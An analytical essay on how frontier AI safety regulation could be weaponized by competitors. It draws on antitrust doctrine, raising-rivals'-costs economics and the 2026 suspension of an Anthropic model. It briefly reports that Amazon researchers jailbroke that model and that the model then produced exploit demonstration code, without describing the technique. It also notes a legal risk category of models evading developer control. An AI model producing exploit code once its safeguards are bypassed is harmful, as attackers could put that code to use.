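# Designing AI safety regulation that competitors cannot weaponize against each other

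## How frontier AI is overseen and where a competitor can step in

When a company warns the government that a competitor's AI model is unsafe, the competitor can lose its customers for weeks before officials decide whether the warning was sound. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI systems, and these rules depend in part on outsiders who object, complain or report. These outsiders may be worried engineers, university laboratories or other AI companies. A *rival filing* is any petition, objection, complaint, report or bid about a competitor that a company, or someone acting for it, submits to an authority. It can reveal a real danger, slow the competitor down, or do both.

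### The companies, and what a lost week costs them

The strictest rules apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and do research on request. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

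Frontier AI developers replace their models every few months, so they have little time to earn back what each one cost. If a model has six months before something better displaces it, a 30-day delay takes away a sixth of its commercial life. The same delay would take away about 0.2% of the life of a power station that runs for forty years.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case so far. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised security concerns about the models with senior officials, according to Asia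 Bulletin's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after about 19 days off the market.

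Anthropic and the administration disagree about who was to blame. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released on the day of the order, called the affair a misunderstanding and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in reacting to the concerns. Neither of Anthropic's statements attributes a commercial motive to Amazon, which has mixed interests. Amazon builds its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

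Those 19 days are an example of *process harm*, the loss a company suffers while a matter is pending, as opposed to loss from the final decision. That decision allowed Fable 5 back on sale with an extra filter, but it could not restore the lost time.

### Four ways to reach a frontier developer

A competitor can affect a frontier developer through four kinds of official procedure. Not all of them exist yet for AI safety, and the details vary by law.

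A *licence or approval* is permission that a company must hold before it may release or run a model. The developer applies to an agency, which decides, and outsiders, including competitors, can often object. The developer cannot sell the model while an objection is being argued, even if the objection turns out to be wrong. Some licensing systems also have an *automatic stay*, a rule that stops the activity as soon as someone objects, until the agency has dealt with the objection. No American law requires a licence for a frontier model, although the export controls on Fable 5 had much the same effect as suspending a licence.

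An *audit* is an independent check on whether a developer does what the law and its own published promises require. A *complaint* is an outsider's claim to an authority that the developer is not doing so. Auditors report what they find, but a regulator, an attorney general or a court decides what happens next. Anyone can write to an attorney general, but laws that require the authority to answer, or let the complainant go to court, are less common. The developer can normally keep selling during an investigation, but it incurs legal fees, loses staff time, and has customers who delay buying until they know the outcome. An *interim measure*, a temporary restriction imposed before the investigation ends, does the developer much more harm.

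An *incident report* is a notice to an authority that a model has done harm or come close to it. Developers file reports about themselves because the law requires it, and some laws, including California's, also accept reports from the public. The agency that receives a report decides whether to investigate it or pass it on. Often nothing happens to the company in the meantime, but news of a report can worry customers, and an agency with emergency powers can act the same day. Amazon's warning worked much like an incident report, though no federal AI safety statute provided a channel for it.

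In a *valuation review*, an official, in the United States usually a state attorney general, checks that assets change hands at a fair value, for instance when a charity moves its business into a for-profit company. The review doesn't assess safety, but it is relevant because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and whoever controls a frontier developer also controls its safety policy. Competitors can submit objections or make their own bid, which gives the official a price to consider. Until the review ends, the company may be unable to close the deal or raise money that depends on it.

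### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, though several bills are before Congress. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified tests (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird stresses. Ten days after the signing, export controls still drove Fable 5 off the market. Officials can therefore stop a release without a licensing law, but there is no settled procedure for doing so and no rule about what a warning must contain before they act on it. Anthropic's complaint on June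 12 was partly about this. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process.

Most binding law comes from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

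At the center of SB 53 is a duty to publish a *frontier AI framework*. A large frontier developer must write down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, put the document on its website, and then comply with it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

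- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

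SB 53 does not prescribe how good a framework must be. It requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. But under SB 53 each developer writes the standard that the state then holds it to, so a cautious company that promises a lot gives its competitors more to complain about than a company that promises little.

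The statute also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish a document or report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, so a competitor that believes a rival has made a false statement must persuade the attorney general to act. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had by then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and dropped a requirement for independent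 audits starting in 2030. A company right at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue and far less than the company would lose from three weeks off the market.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to revise it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The revision brought the act close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish and follow frameworks, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety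 incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AI Law Wiki lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. One real difference from California is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services enforces the act. The department can write rules, which could determine how much weight a competitor's letter carries.

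Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California still does not require audits. It has a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and the criteria for selecting them are due by May 1, 2027 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026). Even so, Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats the three state laws together as essentially a national framework.

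The European Union's 2024 AI Act sends more information to regulators and less to the public than California's law does, as Davis Wright Tremaine also notes. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine providers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion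 could therefore be fined up to €300 million, which makes an accusation under the Act much more serious than one under California's law. Companies that build on a model, some of which compete with its provider, have a right to complain about the provider.

### Why regulators need competitors

SB 53 follows an approach that Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*. The state trusts frontier developers to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. But an agency that leaves the design of safety practices to companies because it lacks expertise will probably struggle to notice when one of them falls short. The statutes also have gaps. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover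 a hack involving OpenAI. When the law does not require a developer to disclose information, officials depend on what others choose to tell them.

Employees are one such source, and SB 53 protects those who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger. But employees mainly know their own company's models, and may put their careers at risk by talking. A competitor doesn't face that risk. Its engineers know how these models fail because they train similar ones, and it owns the computing equipment to run large tests. It can also profit from a flaw in a rival's product, so it has a reason to keep looking after a public agency would have moved on.

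The Fable 5 case gives this argument some support. Anthropic estimates that before the release, it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them, and the government knew of it within three days of the release. In response to the researchers' report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

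Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models and found that all of them, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, Amazon's finding was true but the flaw added little danger. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, however, and officials had no neutral way to judge the flaw's severity because the industry has no agreed scale for how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the scale for judging a competitor's warning will itself be written by competitors.

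A company's competitors are the people most able to find faults in its model, but they also have the most to gain from reporting them. An agency that ignored their warnings would lose that expertise. Because every model has flaws, an agency that acted immediately on every warning would let any company force a rival's model off the market by finding one.

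## What counts as using a safety rule against a competitor

*Weaponization* means making a filing against a competitor to subject it to the delay, cost or exposure that the process causes, whatever the authority decides. A company that reports a flaw in a competitor's model to get the regulator to order a fix is not weaponizing the rule, even if it also hopes to win the competitor's customers. The company is weaponizing the rule if it would have sent the same report knowing that the regulator would dismiss it.

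A company can use a safety rule against a competitor even if its filing fails, because the competitor suffers harm from the process itself. *The Economics of Sham Litigation* (Klein 1989), a staff report to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes the allegation that an electric utility sued several towns to stop them from selling the bonds they needed to build their own power stations. The utility didn't have to win, because investors avoid bonds that are the subject of a lawsuit.

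Honest filings also cause process harm. *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* (McAfee and Vakkur, 2004) reports that Wal-Mart's suit against Visa and MasterCard had produced more than 430 depositions (sworn interviews) and five million pages of documents before it reached trial. A pending case can be this burdensome whether or not the claim is good, so the amount of process harm cannot by itself identify an abuse.

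Klein's test compares what a company expects to gain from a lawsuit with what it expects to spend. Let B be the expected gain from winning on the merits, L the cost of the case, and X the gain from the process regardless of who wins. An honest plaintiff sues when B is greater than L. A suit is strategic when B is less than L but B + X is greater than L, so the company would not have sued without X. This also covers mixed motives, where neither B nor X alone would justify the cost.

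Any profit that depends on the final decision belongs in B, even if it comes from having one fewer competitor. A company that wants a rival's model banned because the ban would be profitable is still seeking a decision. The federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook drew a similar distinction for antitrust cases in *Premier Electrical Construction Co. v. National Electrical Contractors Association, Inc.* (1987), separating injuries that result from persuading the government from injuries that occur however the government responds.

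### Capture, lobbying, protectionism and justified complaints

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies bend a rule, or the regulator's general policy, to their advantage. *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (Elhauge, 1992) describes how an established billboard company persuaded a city council, whose members it had long supported politically, to restrict new billboards, which effectively shut out a new competitor. The council's decision caused the competitor's loss, since the competitor could have built its billboards if the council had refused.

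A company can weaponize even a good safety rule, for example by filing a complaint that keeps a competitor's product off the market while officials review the complaint. The competitor loses time and money before anyone has decided anything, even if it eventually wins. Capture, in which a company gets the rule itself written in its favour, needs a different remedy. Redrafting a biased safety standard deals with capture, but it doesn't help a company waiting for a decision on a complaint. A company can also do both, by lobbying for a right to object to competitors' licences and then using that right to stall them. Critics who accuse AI companies of seeking rules that favour them are usually alleging capture.

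Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials to adopt, change or drop a policy. It's often selfish, but the lobbyist wants the decision they ask for. Elhauge thinks true shams are rare, especially before legislatures, because a political campaign seldom burdens a competitor enough to injure it. Unlike a letter to a senator, a letter to an agency that can suspend a model might stop its launch.

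A government is protectionist when it uses a rule to favour its own country's companies. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes governments that use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies sometimes try to capture the same rules. A domestic company might complain about a foreign competitor because it expects officials to be biased in its favour. The company is not weaponizing the process, because it wants the decision itself, though that decision may be protectionist.

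A justified complaint identifies a real danger or breach, and the filer wants the authority to deal with it. The competitor may lose a great deal of money as a result. Safety rules exist partly to impose that loss, and the complaint is still justified if the filer profits from it.

### Why delay is cheaper than a price war

The economic theory begins with *raising rivals' costs*, which means gaining an advantage by making competitors' operations slower or more expensive instead of improving one's own. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compared this with *predatory pricing*, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market and then raises its prices.

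Predatory pricing is expensive for a large company because it loses money on everything it sells. Suppose a company that sells 60 million units cuts its price to $1 below cost, and a competitor that sells 10 million units has to match it. If their costs are the same, the large company loses $60 million and the competitor loses $10 million. The large company gets this money back only if the competitor leaves and no one else enters when prices rise. But the competitor can shrink instead of leaving, then expand again later.

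Raising a competitor's costs avoids most of these problems. Salop and Scheffman point out that the competitor doesn't have to leave the market, because higher costs make it cut its output at once, and the other company can then raise its price or take more of the market. That company has no deliberate losses to recover, so it doesn't need more money than its target. The threat is also more believable because carrying it out is profitable from the start. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

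In their model, the strategy is profitable if the price the dominant company can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a new testing requirement raises the market price by $2 a unit and the dominant company's costs by $0.50. The company then earns an extra $1.50 per unit, paid by its customers. The gain is larger when customers cut back less in response to higher prices.

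Salop and Scheffman were mainly concerned with costs that rise with output, such as wages. In *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the older literature concentrated on these variable costs, and they study fixed costs instead. Klein treats delay as a separate form of attack, which keeps a competitor out of the market for a time without changing its later production costs. Klein's account fits frontier AI more closely, because models have short commercial lives.

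Robert Bork had already applied the idea to government procedures in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), which is sceptical of most other claims of predation. Klein cites Bork for the view that an established company can impose high costs on a newcomer at little cost to itself, and that the total loss to consumers may be large. When a newcomer needs permission to enter a market, the established company only has to object, and the newcomer then has to justify its entry.

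Filing a complaint with an agency can be even cheaper than suing, because the agency's staff investigate. Benson, Greenhut and Holcombe (1987) cite a 1969 claim by Richard Posner, later a federal judge, that FTC investigations usually began at the request of companies, trade associations and unions. Posner said these groups wanted, at best, to shift the costs of their private litigation.

Companies can use even antitrust law, which is meant to protect competition, to hold back their competitors. Baumol and Ordover (1985) warned in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* that antitrust institutions could become "the most powerful instrument in the hands of those who wish to subvert" competition. McAfee and Vakkur later listed seven strategic uses of antitrust suits, including discouraging a new competitor from entering and stopping a successful one from competing hard. They added that the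 plaintiffs sometimes had real violations to complain about. A safety law's good purpose therefore doesn't prevent companies from misusing it.

It is much less clear how often companies do this. Klein found 117 cases between 1972 and 1985 in which a company accused another of sham litigation, and concluded that the problem might be smaller than legal writers had suggested. *Controlling the Competitor Plaintiff in Antitrust Litigation* discusses Edward Snyder and Thomas Kauper's survey of private antitrust cases from 1973 to 1983, which was generally critical of the literature on raising rivals' costs. But this evidence comes from the courts, where suing is expensive and the defendant can usually keep trading, so it offers little reassurance about an agency that anyone can complain to for free and that can take a product off the market.

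### When a filing pays

The decision to file for delay alone comes down to one inequality. The company gains from filing when

p × D × G > c + q × F

where p is the chance that the filing causes a delay, D is the length of the delay in days, and G is what the filer gains per day. On the other side, c is the cost of filing, q is the chance that an authority finds the filing abusive, and F is the penalty if it does. The left side is Klein's X, the gain from the process. Klein's B is missing because the company expects nothing from the final decision.

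Suppose, using invented figures, that a filing has a 20% chance of delaying a competitor's model by 18 days, and each day of delay is worth $2 million to the filer. The expected gain is 0.2 × 18 × $2 million, or $7.2 million. Preparing the filing costs $0.3 million, which leaves $6.9 million. If the filer has a 5% chance of being caught, the filing stops being worthwhile once the penalty reaches $6.9 million ÷ 0.05, or $138 million.

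If the authority can settle the matter in two days, the expected gain falls to $0.8 million. After the cost of filing, $0.5 million is left, and a penalty of $10 million is enough. The table gives the results for other delays, with everything else unchanged.

| Length of delay | Expected gain before costs | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| 2 days | $0.8 million | $10 million |
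| 7 days | $2.8 million | $50 million |
| 18 days | $7.2 million | $138 million |
| 30 days | $12 million | $234 million |

Each extra day of delay adds $8 million to the penalty needed to deter an abusive filing. If the delay is shorter than 18 hours, the filer would lose money even without a penalty. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to developers, not to the people who complain about them. Even if it applied to filers, it would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of an abusive filing, assuming a 5% chance of detection.

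Compensation would not be enough either. Suppose the competitor loses $10 million a day, and $2 million of that goes to the filer as new business. An 18-day delay then costs the competitor $180 million. But the filer pays compensation only if the delay happens and the authority finds abuse. If those events are independent, the expected compensation is 0.2 × 0.05 × $180 million, or $1.8 million, which is less than the $6.9 million the filer stands to gain.

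Each $1 million added to the filing cost c lowers the necessary penalty by $20 million. But honest filers pay the higher cost too, including university laboratories that have no G to offset it.

G is hard to estimate in practice and can be negative. Given Amazon's mixed interests, a day without Claude Fable 5 might have earned or cost it money. The public record does not show that Amazon wanted the delay for its own sake, so on present evidence its warning does not count as weaponization. G is also smaller in a market with several competitors, because the filer bears the whole cost of filing but shares the displaced customers with other companies.

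The inequality leaves out retaliation. Every frontier model has flaws, so a company that files a complaint against a competitor can expect one in return. McAfee and Vakkur observe that the threat of a countersuit evens out the costs of litigation. That threat may discourage abuse, but it could also discourage true warnings. They also describe antitrust suits as a cheap way to punish a company that breaks a cooperative arrangement with its competitors. Frontier developers could similarly reach a tacit agreement not to report each other's dangerous models, and punish any company that breaks it by filing many complaints against it.

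### Four hard cases

Suppose a company finds that a competitor's model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and gladly reports it because it hates the competitor. This is not weaponization if the company wants the regulator to act, because hostility toward a competitor is different from indifference to the outcome. Even if the company cared only about the weeks of bad publicity, the regulator would still have to deal with the model's instructions. Whether the company behaved badly is a separate question from whether the regulator should act on its report.

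A false complaint made in good faith can also harm a competitor. For example, an engineer might misread a test and report that a competitor's model can copy itself onto outside servers. The regulator suspends the model, repeats the test and finds no evidence of this. This isn't weaponization, but the competitor loses as many days of sales as it would have lost to a malicious complaint. Penalties for abuse wouldn't help the competitor in this case. A faster review, or a rule that keeps the model on sale during the review unless the danger is severe, would help regardless of the complainant's motive.

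Timing matters most when the complaint is true but trivial. Suppose a company notices a missing paragraph in a competitor's published safety framework, waits three months, and complains on the eve of a major launch. The correction itself is worth almost nothing to the complaining company, so B is tiny, while delaying the launch could be worth millions. Klein reports that Posner (1983) reasoned similarly in *Grip-Pak, Inc. v. Illinois Tool Works, Inc*, where he argued that some claims have a little merit but are worth too little for anyone to sue on them for their own sake. The three-month wait is good evidence of weaponization because the company passed up an equally easy chance to have the omission fixed earlier. If it had found the omission only that week, or if the omission concerned only the new model, the same timing would prove very little.

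The hardest case to classify is a company that files many weak objections and one sound one. Suppose a company files 20 objections, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance that at least one causes a delay is about 64%. Each objection seems too weak to matter on its own, and the sound one makes the whole campaign look respectable. Something like this happened among Californian trucking companies. According to Elhauge, the established companies were accused of opposing newcomers' licence applications regardless of merit, yet they had won 21 of 40 cases. A good success rate therefore doesn't rule out a policy of filing regardless of merit. The sensible course is to judge the company's conduct by the whole campaign but examine each filing separately, so that the sound one still gets a hearing.

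### Whether motive should matter

The definition of weaponization refers to a purpose. There is nonetheless a serious argument that an authority should pay no attention to why a company filed:

1. An authority wants warnings for what they reveal about a model, and a flaw is equally dangerous whatever the reason for reporting it.
2. Nearly every competitor that files stands to gain, so self-interest doesn't distinguish abusive filings from useful ones.
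3. Officials cannot reliably find out why a company filed.
4. If a bad motive counts against filers, some companies with true warnings will keep quiet.
5. An authority should therefore judge the filing by its content and ignore the motive.

The claim that only a filing's content matters is strongest when officials can check that content quickly, such as when an engineer can run the filing's instructions to reproduce a flaw. Many safety claims are harder to check. An authority that must decide overnight whether to suspend a model has to rely partly on the filer's word, and it has reason to be careful when the filer profits from being believed. Officials can establish that financial interest from ownership and sales records without needing to know what the filer was thinking.

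Self-interest does seem useless for separating the cases, since almost all competitors have it. Wanting the delay rather than the decision is a narrower motive that would in principle separate them. Klein compares B with L to try to infer that motive from facts that outsiders can observe. The comparison works badly between direct competitors. If a complaint is 99% likely to fail but would otherwise lead to a permanent ban worth $500 million to the filer (again invented figures), B is $5 million. That is far more than the $0.3 million cost of filing, so the complaint would pass Klein's test.

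Elhauge gives the best reasons for doubting that officials can discover motives. Anyone can allege a bad motive, and courts find such allegations hard to dismiss early. The accused company controls most of the evidence about its own thinking. Judges may then fall back on their prejudices, such as that only professionals can put self-interest aside, or that unions are public-spirited and managers are not. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by trusting a university spin-off more than a large technology company when their evidence is identical. Elhauge would apply the same presumption about financial interest to everyone.

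Still, there is sometimes evidence of motive. Klein quotes Bork's account of the California trucking case, in which the established companies allegedly set up a joint fund to oppose every application and told smaller companies they could avoid the expense by not applying. Such evidence can support a penalty after an investigation, but it rarely exists when a warning arrives and the authority has to decide whether to investigate.

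The fear of silencing true warnings also has some formal support. Klein shows that if filers risk an expensive counterattack, some legitimate suits with a small expected benefit are no longer worth filing. Similarly, a company with a true but modest warning about a competitor's model gains little if it is right and may face years of litigation over its motives if the competitor accuses it of abuse. Klein also points out that an accusation of abuse can itself be a sham, made to harass a competitor that had a legitimate complaint.

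These arguments make a convincing case that an authority should examine a warning, but a weaker case for never penalizing the filer, because a company could then repeatedly file for delay without consequence. They also offer little guidance on what should happen to the competitor while the authority examines the warning. Elhauge disregards a petitioner's motive because a disinterested official, accountable to the public, makes the decision. Under an automatic stay, the competitor's model goes off the market before any such official has decided anything. The company that filed the objection has imposed the restriction itself, and it profits for as long as the restriction lasts.

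## How antitrust law separates real petitions from sham ones

American courts have decided since 1961 when a company may use official procedures against its competitors. Most of the cases arise under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which prohibits attempts to monopolize a market and agreements that restrain trade. A company that wins a private antitrust suit recovers three times its loss, so if a competitor's complaint cost a developer $180 million, as in the invented 18-day delay, the developer could claim $540 million. It would probably lose because of *Noerr-Pennington immunity*, the rule that genuine attempts to influence government do not violate antitrust law even when they aim to harm competitors.

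### Petitions made for selfish reasons

The rule comes from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case between railroads and truckers. Twenty-four railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business. They persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The firm wrote most of the campaign material but made it look like the work of independent citizens and civic groups. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and awarded damages.

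The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that representative government depends on people telling it what they want, that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business rather than politics, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. It added, in a point that applies directly to AI safety, that people who hope to gain an advantage over their competitors probably supply much of the information governments act on, so a rule silencing them would leave officials less informed.

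The Court disapproved of the fake civic groups, which the truckers had also used, but held that they made no difference under the Sherman Act. A *front complainant* is a person or group that files in its own name while a competitor secretly funds or directs the filing. The holding means that such a complainant can be lawful under antitrust law, at least in a political campaign. A duty to reveal who is paying would have to come from another law.

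The Court left one exception, for a campaign that is "a mere sham" to cover a direct attack on a competitor's business relationships. The railroads plainly wanted the governor's veto, so their campaign was not a sham, and the Court gave little guidance on how to recognize one.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to the executive branch in *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company said that the miners' union and the large coal operators had conspired to drive small operators out of business. Among other things, they had jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. A jury set the small company's damages at $90,000 before trebling. The Court overturned the judgment because companies may lobby officials together even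 if they intend to eliminate competition, and even if the lobbying is part of a larger illegal scheme.

The larger scheme had no such protection. The Court held that the union could be liable for a private agreement with the large operators to impose their wage scale on other companies. Similarly, if several AI companies lobbied for restrictions on a competitor's model and also agreed among themselves not to sell that competitor computing power, the competitor could sue over the boycott but not the lobbying.

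### Opposing every licence application

In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the immunity to petitions before agencies and courts. A company may oppose a competitor's licence application, even if it hopes to eliminate the competitor. But the Court also let the Californian truckers who had brought the case go to trial. They alleged that the established companies paid monthly, in proportion to their income, into a joint fund for opposing applications, and pursued their objections through rehearings and appeals.

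The Court thought such a campaign, if proved, could effectively close the agencies and courts to newcomers. An agency may overlook one baseless claim, but "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" can show that a company is abusing the process. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart said the newcomers should have the chance to prove that the established companies' real aim was to stop them from applying at all.

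The opinion leaves unclear whether a sham pattern can include claims with merit, and courts are still arguing about it. The truckers alleged that their opponents filed "with or without probable cause, and regardless of the merits", which would include some claims with merit, but the Court's phrase about a pattern refers only to baseless ones. The Court didn't have to resolve the question because it was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for a trial.

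### Private standards

The immunity is weaker when companies write the safety standard themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many states and cities adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes. Indian Head, which made plastic tubes, asked the association to approve those too. There was some scientific reason to worry that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire.

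Allied Tube, the largest American maker of the steel tubes, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in expenses, or about $435 a voter, and directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had genuinely believed, at least in part, that the plastic was unsafe. It still held the company liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages before trebling.

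The Supreme Court upheld the result because Allied Tube had helped to make the decision, in a private association whose members had a financial interest in the outcome, rather than merely trying to persuade an independent body. The Court said the company could still lobby governments and present accurate scientific evidence to the association. The association approved the plastic tubes for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

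This case matters for the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the companies rigged the scale to make a competitor's flaws look worse than their own, and customers then avoided the competitor, the companies could not rely on the immunity. The immunity would be more likely to protect them if a government adopted the scale and banned the competitor's model under it. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard Setting Organization* describes a later appeals court ruling that distinguished between harm caused by a standard's own effect on the market and harm caused directly by government action.

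### The two-part test

In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), the billboard case that Elhauge discusses, the established company controlled more than 95% of the local market when it lobbied for limits on new billboards. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the newcomer six to three, according to Ballotpedia's *City of Columbia et al. v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc*. It limited the sham exception to companies that use the governmental process itself, rather than its outcome, as a weapon. The definition of weaponization draws the same line. The established company wanted the restrictions it asked for, so its lobbying was not a sham, even if it also hoped to delay the newcomer. A lawyer who had filed a brief for a builders' association said in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits* that under the ruling a back-room deal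 could determine who gets the business.

Two years later the Court turned this distinction into a test, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993). A hotel in Palm Springs rented films on videodisc to its guests. Columbia and seven other studios, which licensed films to hotels through a cable system, sued it for copyright infringement in 1983 and lost. The hotel claimed that the lawsuit was a sham meant to protect the studios' own business. The Court disagreed, and held that a lawsuit is a sham only if

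- it is *objectively baseless*, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win; and
- the company that filed it was trying to interfere directly with a competitor's business through the process instead of the outcome.

Courts must decide whether a suit was baseless before they look at motive. The studios' suit was reasonable when they filed it, because the law was unsettled and they might have won in two other parts of the country. The hotel therefore had no right to see the documents that would have shown why the studios sued.

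This order leaves almost no room for Klein's comparison of a suit's expected gain with its cost, and the Court expressly rejected Posner's similar reasoning in *Grip-Pak*. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the studios should win but thought the test too broad. He pointed to an earlier case in which someone had litigated for ten years and recovered one dollar. Stevens suggested that a suit with some chance of success might still be a sham if it was so expensive that nobody would have brought it except to harm a competitor through the process itself.

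To see how the test works, suppose two developers, Larch and Birch, compete for a government contract. Birch's safety framework promises that outside assessors will test "each new model" for help with biological weapons. Birch then releases an update to a model the assessors have already tested, without having them test the update. Larch complains to California's attorney general that Birch has broken its framework and so violated SB 53. Larch's executives write to each other that they don't care what the attorney general decides, as long as the investigation lasts until the government awards the contract. The attorney general drops the matter after four months, but Birch has lost the contract, which would have earned it $40 million in profit. Birch sues Larch for $120 million.

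1. The court first decides whether Larch was petitioning the government. It was, since it asked a public official to enforce a statute.
2. The court then asks whether the complaint was objectively baseless. It wasn't, because a reasonable person could think that an updated model is a "new" one, and no court has interpreted the promise. Birch loses here, and the executives' messages never matter.
3. Now suppose that the assessors had in fact tested the update, that Birch had published their report, and that Larch had read it. The complaint would then be baseless, so the court would consider the messages. They are good evidence that Larch wanted the investigation and not a ruling.
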